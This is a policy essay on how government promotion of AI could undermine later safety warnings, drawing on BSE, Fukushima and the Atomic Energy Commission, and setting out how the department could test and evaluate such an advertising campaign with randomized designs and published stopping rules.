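The study proves less than its many citations suggest. The students were predicting their own reactions to invented news, and the bad news, such as a cover-up, was bigger than the good news, such as a year without incidents. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, ran a similar test with 396 British people and news about GM food. Bad news again had more effect on average, but most respondents already leaned against GM food. People with clear opinions largely interpreted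 the news to fit those opinions, while bad news still had more effect on people without a strong view. Mathew White and Richard Eiser (2005) found that the gap between the effects of bad and good news also depends on how dangerous people think the hazard is and how specific the news is.

If the story about the painkillers broke during the example campaign, people who already disliked AI would probably take it as proof that the department had misled them. Enthusiasts would tend to excuse the chatbot, and some would ignore the warning. The department would have the most to lose among undecided viewers, the people it most needs to reach.

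### Britain and mad cow disease

British officials spent years reassuring the public about bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which vets first identified in cattle in 1986. In 1989 a scientific working party judged it most unlikely that BSE would affect human health, but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong. Ministers and officials often repeated the judgment without the caveat. The example campaign would likewise repeat the White House economists' forecast about jobs without its caveat.

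In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered a hamburger to his four-year-old daughter in front of television cameras. On March 20, 1996, the government announced that BSE had probably infected people. The human form of the disease has since killed 178 people in Britain.

The official inquiry into BSE, led by the senior judge Lord Phillips, concluded that the government did not lie to the public (*Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry*, 2000). The government believed that the risk to people was remote, and it feared an alarmist overreaction. But the inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake. When the truth came out, the public "felt that they had been betrayed", and confidence in official statements about risk became "a further casualty of BSE". Officials can therefore lose the public's trust even when they believe what they say.

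The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says* attributes the reassurance partly to a desire to protect beef exports, while the inquiry found that the agriculture ministry had no policy of favoring farmers over consumers. The Commerce Department could not offer a similar defense, because its campaign's stated purpose would be to promote an industry.

The belief that beef was safe also weakened the precautions. In 1989 the government banned the riskiest parts of cattle, such as the brain and spinal cord, from human food. But officials did not tell the public, or the people who had to apply and enforce the ban, that human lives might depend on it. In 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord attached to carcasses that slaughterhouses had passed as fit to eat. Similarly, a hospital manager persuaded that AI is safe might stop having pharmacists check the doses the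 software recommends.

BSE is a single case, but a small experiment found a similar loss of trust. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a new Covid-19 vaccine. Half read that it was 60 percent effective, and half read that it was 50 to 70 percent effective and that the data did not allow a more precise figure. Everyone then learned that the most reliable research put the figure nearer 40 percent.

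Both announcements were wrong, since 40 is outside the range too. Participants trusted the two versions of the representative equally at first, but the one who had sounded certain then lost more trust, by about a third of a standard deviation. The cautious announcement also promised less about lifting restrictions, so the range may not explain the whole difference.

Neither the inquiry nor the experiment shows that people stop believing warnings. After BSE, many British people readily believed that products were dangerous. When a 1998 study, since discredited, linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, some parents refused it for their children even though the government insisted it was safe. Newspaper coverage contributed a lot to these refusals, so nobody can say how much BSE did.

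A false reassurance can weaken a later warning, because most useful warnings include a reassurance. For example, a notice about a chatbot's faulty painkiller advice would tell people to stop asking it about medicines and add that their pharmacy's own software did not have the same fault. People who no longer believe official reassurances might believe the warning but not the reassurance, and stop using software that protects them.

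### Japan's safety myth

In 2012 an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported on the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear power plant. Its chairman, the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could have foreseen and prevented. For decades the government and the utilities had assured towns near reactors that a severe accident could not happen, a belief the Japanese call the "safety myth".

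The commission described how this assurance limited what the regulators could do. They told the utilities that a long loss of all electric power was too unlikely to plan for, then asked them to write the justification for leaving it out. The power company that ran Fukushima opposed new rules, partly because they could weaken its position in lawsuits, and the regulators gave way. The commission wrote that the regulators were reluctant to write new rules because they had "firmly committed themselves to the idea that nuclear power plants were safe".

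Plans for warning the public suffered too. In 2006, when nuclear advisers wanted to bring Japan's evacuation planning into line with international standards, the safety agency objected, partly because the change might make residents anxious. When the government ordered the first evacuation on the night of the 2011 Fukushima accident, only about 20 percent of people in the town hosting the plant knew about the accident. Some evacuees moved several times or went to places with more radiation.

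This effect works on the officials, so it does not depend on viewers believing the advertisements. In the example, the testers' report about the painkillers would reach a press office with "AI is safe" on its home page. A routine notice would look like an admission, and somebody would suggest waiting for more data. The wording might also get softer with each review.

Recent events in Washington are some evidence against this fear. By September 29, 2026, two weeks after his "hoax" posts, the president had an agreement with the leading AI companies on voluntary safety measures. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president presented it as a way of working with the companies instead of regulating them. A president can apparently drop a slogan that quickly when the news is bad enough. A department with signed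 contracts, lessons in thousands of schools and a report due to Congress would probably find it harder to drop its slogan. The Japanese regulators had been repeating theirs for decades.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

A 1954 US law made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging private nuclear power and protecting the public from its dangers. One argument for combining these jobs was that few people outside the commission understood reactors.

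In 1956 a utility group applied to build an experimental reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission's safety advisory committee wrote that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could operate there without endangering the public. The commission kept the letter from the public and granted the construction permit anyway. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the committee in law and requiring it to publish its reports on reactor applications. The reactor opened, and in 1966 part of its fuel melted, though little radiation escaped.

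The AEC withheld another study in 1965. Its scientists had updated an earlier estimate of the worst possible accident and found that one at a larger reactor could kill as many as 45,000 people. The commission told Congress in general terms that the consequences could be worse than the earlier estimate, but it did not publish the numbers until 1973, when critics threatened to sue for them. Officials had a reason to hesitate, because the study included little about how unlikely such an accident was, but they could have published the figure and explained this limitation.

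In 1974, Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), giving its research and promotion work to one new agency and its safety work to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The same year, Congress removed the National Transportation Safety Board from the Transportation Department, reasoning that people who investigate accidents may have to criticize the department.

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, a presidential commission found that some of the "old promotional philosophy" still influenced how the NRC regulated, despite the split. Much of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC and kept its habits.

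### What candor costs and earns

Officials are partly right to worry that frankness will scare people. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) found that telling people about a vaccine's drawbacks made them less willing to take it but more trusting of the health authorities. The study had more than 13,000 participants, half of them Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered their trust.

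An agency might reasonably prefer acceptance to trust if it will never need the public's attention again. The Commerce Department will need it, because the department also houses the government's AI testers. Its slogan is a vague reassurance, and the vaccine result suggests that it could end up with neither acceptance nor trust. However, people may judge a vaccine, which they can refuse, differently from a technology that is already all around them.

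Admitting uncertainty reduces trust less than many officials fear, if they express it in numbers. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the first, 1,122 people read a figure for British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming since 1880. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a range, and some also read that it could be somewhat higher or lower. They all rated their trust from 1 to 7.

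| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the people who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|
| The figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The figure, which "could be somewhat higher or lower" | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range did not lower trust in the writers, while the vague sentence lowered it slightly. Across all four experiments, a range slightly lowered trust in the number and had almost no effect on trust in the source. In the migration experiment, people's prior opinions affected how much they trusted the figure, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty. On the BBC site, readers of a news story about unemployment trusted the statisticians equally whether or not the story gave a range.

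Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries, using Covid-19 figures, and got much the same result. In a second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, the result also held for projections, which is relevant to AI because most of the disputed numbers are forecasts. The president's economists had already published a very wide range for AI's effect on GDP. These studies suggest that the department could print such a range without losing much trust, although the ranges tested were far narrower.

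Older research is less encouraging. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, studies by Branden Johnson and Slovic found that when a government agency gave a range for an environmental risk, some people thought the agency was honest and others thought it was incompetent or dishonest. In one study, about 40 percent of participants did not think the government was telling the truth. Those studies concerned health risks near people's homes, which resemble the subject of an AI warning more than unemployment figures do.

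Officials can also overstate uncertainty. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its web page on vaccines and autism, which had reflected the scientific consensus that there is no link, to emphasize that a link could not be ruled out. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) reports an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read the old page, the new one or neither. Readers of the new page thought vaccines riskier and trusted the health authority less. The researchers concluded that agencies should still express doubt, but only as much as the evidence supports. The evidence supports a lot of doubt about how AI will affect jobs, but almost none about whether chatbots sometimes invent facts.

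### The government's AI testers

The federal body most likely to discover a dangerous chatbot is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a Commerce Department unit that tests advanced AI models for safety and capability. Its budget is $10 million a year, half of what the example campaign would spend on advertising. It cannot recall a product, so its influence depends on companies letting it test their models and on other people hearing about its findings.

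In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. That month the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had not released the text by September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government, but the administration then declined to hand over the important ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

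In April the Commerce Department hired a director for the center and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the White House officials who run science policy and cybersecurity to help manage the center. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to those two men. A White House official said that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI.

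On November 8 the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026) relies on two former government officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. Critics feared that the White House would alter or mute the center's findings to please the AI industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more attention and money. The center needs both, since its British counterpart has about eight times its budget.

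The White House did not answer the reporters' specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that the president had set up a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on AI's risks from his science advisers and would ensure continued American leadership. The president has said the force is meant to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" (ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026)). That aim is promotional, though it does not rule out safety work.

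The new reporting line seems real, because Reuters and the Associated Press describe similar arrangements from different sources. Neither report contains evidence that anyone has changed a test result. But outsiders have been unable to check since the center stopped publishing, so the lack of evidence is not very reassuring. The government may have good security reasons to keep some results private, since a detailed account of how well a model breaks into computer networks could help criminals. Those reasons do not apply to a finding that a chatbot gives bad advice about painkillers.

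### What the evidence on AI covers

Researchers do not seem to have tested whether seeing an official advertisement for AI makes people less likely to heed a later official warning about it. Most of the argument that promotion weakens warnings therefore relies on evidence about other hazards.

| How promotion could weaken a warning | Best evidence from other hazards | Evidence about AI |
|---|---|---|
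| People stop trusting the promoter | Surveys on nuclear power and GM food | Most Americans already doubt that the government can regulate AI, but promotion may not be the cause |
| A reassurance proves false | BSE; the vaccine experiment by Batteux and colleagues | No direct test |
| Officials avoid contradicting themselves | Japan's safety myth | Mixed: the president moved from "hoax" to a safety agreement in about two weeks |
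| Testers answer to promoters | The Atomic Energy Commission | Partly shown: the testers stopped publishing and now work more closely with the White House |
| Vague reassurance lowers trust | Petersen and colleagues' vaccine experiments | No direct test |

Only the row on testers has much direct evidence about AI, and that evidence is about how the government has organized itself. Nobody has shown that the public missed a warning as a result. The argument that promotion helps is no better supported, because the study of the convicted criminal was about courts and the pill scare was about medicine.

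BSE took years to appear in people, so a false reassurance could last for most of a decade. A chatbot's mistakes are posted on social media within hours, which makes an official reassurance easier to disprove but also makes people less dependent on the government for the warning. Some AI dangers are still hard for the public to see, such as a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen, and people depend almost entirely on the companies and on testers like CAISI to learn about them.

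### What independence would require

CAISSI, which ABC News describes as an independent division of the Commerce Department, lacks the kind of independence the NRC was meant to have. No law establishes it, so a commerce secretary can rename, redirect or close it. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the center into law and authorize its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). Legal status would make the center harder to abolish but would not by itself stop anyone from editing its reports.

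A duty to publish would probably do the most to protect warnings about AI's risks. The 1957 law on the AEC's safety advisers is a good model because it left them inside an agency that promoted reactors but stopped the agency from hiding their reports. Congress could require CAISI to publish a summary of each completed evaluation within a fixed time. If officials withheld details for security reasons, they would have to tell congressional committees what they withheld and why.

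The examples of other agencies suggest that publishing findings can matter more than which department an agency belongs to. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is part of the Transportation Department, which wants people to travel, but it still publishes crash ratings that embarrass carmakers. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a ministry that is keen to attract AI companies, and it publishes many of its findings.

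After BSE, Britain chose more separation between promoting food and warning about its risks, and created the Food Standards Agency, which can publish its advice to ministers. According to The Independent, Lord Phillips's report also recommended that scientific advisers should not "water down" their assessment of a risk to avoid alarming the public. The same rule would be useful for CAISSI, and the officials who write warnings should not need approval from those who run the advertisements.

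Protecting the director from dismissal is harder. Congress could give the job a fixed term and allow dismissal only for good cause, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) that Congress could not protect the single head of a powerful regulatory agency in that way. The case for such protection is stronger for the head of a testing laboratory that cannot punish anyone, though the question would probably end up in court. A requirement to publish the director's reasons for leaving would be easier to defend.

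Moving the testers to the White House would give them better access to the president, which could be useful in an emergency. It would also put them in the office that has promoted AI most loudly, and White House records are generally harder for the public to obtain than a department's. If coordination is the problem, a White House official can read the center's reports when everyone else does, or a day earlier, without supervising the people who write them.

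Independence has drawbacks. The National Transportation Safety Board can only recommend changes, and other agencies sometimes ignore its recommendations for years. A separate CAISI with $10 million and no allies in the administration might lose access to the companies' models, which they provide voluntarily. To make up for this, Congress would have to give it more money and, probably, a legal right to test the models.

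The Commerce Department would not have to wait for Congress before running the example campaign. It could state in writing that CAISI may issue a warning without clearing it with the campaign's staff. It could replace "AI is safe" with a claim that a warning would not contradict, such as "AI can help you, and here is how to check it." Its contracts with television stations and creators should let it pull an advertisement the same day a warning comes out, so that one calling AI safe does not run during the news report about the painkillers.

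## How to test a campaign and report the result

To find out whether the example campaign changes anything, the Commerce Department would have to plan the test before buying airtime. Once the spots have run everywhere, there is no unexposed group to compare viewers with, which was the main difficulty in judging the federal anti-drug ads. The Government Communication Service's *GCS Evaluation Cycle*, a guide for British officials who run campaigns, recommends spending 5 to 10 percent of a paid campaign's resources on evaluation. For this campaign, that would be $1 million to $2 million.

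### Write down the aim and the measures

An aim such as "improve public understanding of AI" can't be tested because no result would count as failure. The department could instead write that, six weeks after the ads end, the share of adults who expect AI to create more jobs than it eliminates will be at least two percentage points higher among people who got the ads than among people who did not.

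The two points should be based on the decision the result will inform. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, advise planning for the smallest difference that would matter and treating published effects as upper bounds, because journals prefer striking results. The department would have to ask what change in opinion would justify spending a second $20 million, a question that is harder to answer honestly once the data are in.

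Favorability cannot be the only measure, because a campaign could raise it by making people careless. The department should also measure whether people trust official warnings about AI. Late in the interview, it could show every respondent a real government warning, such as one about scammers who clone a relative's voice, and ask whether they believe it and what they would do. It should also test knowledge of real risks by mixing true statements, such as "Chatbots sometimes invent sources," with false ones, such as "Reading AI-written text can damage your phone." The false statements would identify people who agree with anything alarming.

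The questionnaire has to come early because getting it approved can take months. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency generally needs the White House budget office's approval before it asks ten or more members of the public the same questions.

### Pretest the spots

The department should show each draft spot to a randomly chosen group and an unrelated advertisement to another group, then ask all of them the same questions. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

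n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the share of people who would agree without the ad, and d is the size of the effect the department wants to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting an effect when the ad has none to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of size d. Setting p at 0.5 is cautious because it makes n largest.

| Effect to detect | People per group |
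|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 3 points | 4,360 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 39,200 |
| 0.9 points | 48,400 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. A pretest can look for a large effect because people answer right after watching, so testing five draft spots against a comparison group would take about 9,400 people. The campaign should drop any spot that makes people less willing to heed the warning, no matter how much it improves their opinion of AI.

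Luck will usually account for part of the measured effect of the best of five spots, so that effect will tend to shrink when the department tests the spot again. For a similar reason, Naqvi and colleagues warn against using the effect from a small pilot to decide the size of the main study.

### Randomize the rollout

Detecting a two-point effect takes 9,800 people who get the campaign and 9,800 who do not. Detecting the 0.9-point change forecast earlier for the example campaign takes about 96,800 people altogether. Interviewing them all once would cost about $484,000, which is manageable. This assumes $5 an interview, the price Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017) used in their examples in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*.

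These figures refer to the average effect on everyone assigned to get the ads, including people who never see them. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a network that promotes randomized trials, notes that if only half of a group takes up a program, the study needs four times as many people. In the earlier forecast, incomplete reach cut a three-point effect to 1.8 points, so each group would need about 12,100 people instead of 4,360.

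Television campaigns are harder to test because stations broadcast to whole regions, so the department would have to assign entire media markets to the campaign at random. People in the same market tend to resemble each other because they read the same local news and may work for the same employer. As a result, 100 interviews in Toledo provide less information than 100 spread across the country. To correct for this, an evaluator divides the number of interviews by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of interviews in each market and ρ measures how alike people in one market are, from 0 (no more alike than people in different markets) to 1 (identical).

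If the department interviews 100 people per market and ρ is 0.01, the design effect is 1.99. Each group then needs about 19,500 interviews instead of 9,800, which takes about 196 markets. Two groups would need about 392 markets, but the United States has only about 210.

If the department split all 210 markets into two equal groups, it could detect an effect as small as about 2.7 points. Interviewing more people in each market would lower that limit, but never below about 1.9 points, so a simple comparison of markets could not confirm a 0.9-point change.

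The number of markets needed depends heavily on ρ, and the value used here is an assumption. If ρ were 0.001, about 108 markets per group would be enough, and if it were 0.02, the department would need about 292. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values found in practice between 0.00 and 0.20. The department could estimate its own ρ from old polls that recorded where people lived.

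The CDC randomized television markets in the 2013 round of its Tips anti-smoking ads. It excluded the 20 largest markets because advertising there was too expensive, then randomly chose 67 of the other 190 to receive more ads (Davis, Shafer and colleagues, 2016, *Does Digital Video Advertising Increase Population-Level Reach of Multimedia Campaigns?*). About 39 percent of smokers in those 67 markets tried to quit, compared with 35 percent in the other 123. This is stronger evidence than the other Tips surveys provide, but every market got some ads, so the test measured only the effect of additional advertising.

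### Designs that need fewer people

Interviewing the same people before and after the campaign helps most. If their first answers explain half the variation in their later ones, the department needs about half as many people. Broockman and colleagues combined a first interview with online surveys of people drawn from a known list, several questions merged into one score, and an unrelated message for the comparison group. In their example of door-to-door canvassing, this cut the cost of a test from over $1 million to about $20,000. The savings would be smaller for television, because much of the original cost came from knocking on doors where nobody answered.

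A first interview also lets an evaluator see who drops out. If the ads annoy critics of AI so much that they skip the follow-up survey, it will look as if the ads persuaded the remaining viewers. An evaluator without the earlier answers could hardly detect this error.

Researchers disagree about whether asking people the same questions twice changes the measured effect. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, ran six studies and found that asking twice made estimates more precise without biasing them. Jordan, Trexler and Ollerenshaw repeated part of that work on a large scale in *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*. According to Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, the larger experiments produced smaller effects when people answered more than once,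 perhaps because people like to stay consistent. This would lead the department to understate both the campaign's benefits and any loss of trust, and only the first error is tolerable. The department could leave several weeks between the interviews and give part of the sample only the second one.

A campaign test should not show each person both the AI spot and the unrelated ad in turn, because someone who saw the AI spot first will still remember it during the second round. Liu and Zhang show that averaging the two rounds distorts the result by half the difference between the two ads' lingering effects, and that the usual check for this problem often misses it.

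Assigning individuals instead of markets removes the design effect. This is easy on online platforms and possible on television. *["Outside Lobbying" over the Airwaves]* reports results for 31,404 voters randomly assigned to three weeks of television ads about either immigration or transgender rights, so each group could serve as a comparison for the other.

If the department wants the spots to run everywhere eventually, it can randomize when they start in each market. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, did this with about $2 million of advertising for Texas governor Rick Perry in 2006. They randomly assigned each market's launch date and volume of television ads, and tracked opinion with a telephone poll. The method is easier to defend to members of Congress because every region eventually gets the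 ads. But once the last market starts, there is no comparison group left.

### Interview people again after weeks

Both experiments show why the department should measure again after the first result. Perry's standing rose by 4.73 points in weeks when the ads aired, but the effect a week later was −0.17 points, according to J-PAL. In the issue-ad experiment, three ads barely changed opinion, and the effect of a fourth disappeared within a day. But voters remembered a fact from one of the ads, much as the Army's recruits had learned facts from its films.

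The UK Government's *Magenta Book*, its general handbook on evaluation, includes the question "Are the changes sustained?" The department could answer this for the example campaign by interviewing people while the ads are running, a week after they end and six weeks after that. An effect that ends with the ads might be enough for a candidate just before an election, but the department has no such deadline.

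### Methods that mislead

Comparing people who remember the ads with people who don't can show a large effect when there is none. Suppose 40 percent of adults follow technology news. Of these, 50 percent approve of AI and 70 percent remember an AI ad. Among everyone else, 20 percent approve and 30 percent remember the ad. Even if the ad changes nobody's mind, about 38 percent of those who remember it will approve of AI, compared with 27 percent of those who don't, and a careless report would credit the ad with the difference.

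View counts measure how much exposure the department bought. Davis and colleagues estimated that each extra percentage point of awareness of the Tips ads cost about $1 million on television and $440,000 online, which is useful for choosing where to advertise. But awareness doesn't show that an ad changed attitudes. Voters in the issue-ad experiment remembered the ads, and few changed their opinions. Engagement is a worse guide, because an angry reply to "AI is safe" counts the same as a grateful one.

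A poll before and after the campaign cannot separate the effect of the ads from the effect of the news. Pessimism about jobs has been growing, so opinion could be lower at the end of a campaign than at the start even if the campaign helped.

The British guide deals with this by forecasting the trend and subtracting the effect of other policies, but its own worked example shows how large the error can be. In the example, a fictional campaign aims to keep 85,000 minor cases out of emergency rooms while doctors' offices extend their hours. The guide assumes that the longer hours will cut such visits by 2.25 percentage points, then subtracts 2.25 percent of them, or 65,760. Taken literally, a cut of 2.25 percentage points would mean 2.25 percent of all emergency visits, or about 548,000, which is more than six times the campaign's target. A comparison group would make the assumption unnecessary.

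### What the bill and the British guide would measure

S. 1699, the U.S. Senate bill, requires the Commerce Department to collect baseline data. This allows a before-and-after comparison, but the bill does not require a comparison group.

| What an evaluator would want to know | S. 1699 | British guide |
|---|---|---|
| How many people the campaign reached | Required | Recommended |
| Whether they engaged with it and liked it | Required | Recommended |
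| Whether they changed what they do | Required, as "adoption of best practices" | Recommended |
| Whether their opinions changed | Optional | Recommended |
| Whether it had unintended effects | Optional | Recommended |
| Whether they trust later warnings | Optional | Trust in the agency, not in its warnings |
| What would have happened without it | Baseline data only | A forecast of the trend |

The bill's most useful indicator is adoption of best practices. If the campaign taught older people to hang up and call back when a grandchild phones asking for money, the department could measure whether they do this more often than a comparison group does. Neither the bill nor the guide prevents officials from running a better test than it calls for.

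The Secretary would choose the other indicators and update them every year as products and public concerns change. Annual updates make sense for a fast-moving technology, but they would also let a department drop a measure with poor results. Reporting the original measures alongside any new ones would prevent this.

### Set a stopping point and publish the result

Before the launch, the department should decide what result would end the campaign. It could commit to pulling the ads if, at any scheduled check, people who got them are at least two percentage points less likely than the comparison group to say they would follow the official warning. With 9,800 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 1.4 points, so chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large. Checking every day would make false alarms much more likely, so the department should also set the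 dates of the checks in advance.

Missing real harm is a worse mistake here than stopping too early. Naqvi and colleagues suggest a 90 or 95 percent chance of detecting an effect when missing it would have serious consequences, and 90 percent would raise the sample to about 13,100 per group. Someone outside the campaign's staff should read the results and have the authority to stop the ads, since the people who made them are likely to want to keep running them.

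Before the first ad airs, the department should publish the questions, the sample size, the target, the stopping point and the date it will release the results. On that date, it should report estimates with their ranges. A finding of "no significant loss of trust" could mislead readers, because a study with 500 people in each group could easily miss a loss of five points.

Suppose the test finds that the ads raised the share of people who expect AI to create jobs by 0.6 points, when the department had aimed for 2. An honest report would give both figures and add that the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.8 points to a rise of 2.0. It would give the same figures for trust in warnings and knowledge of risks, and for Republicans and Democrats separately, with a margin of error of about two points for each party. A press office might instead write that the campaign "reached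 160 million Americans, and most found it informative," which leaves out whether the ads changed attitudes.
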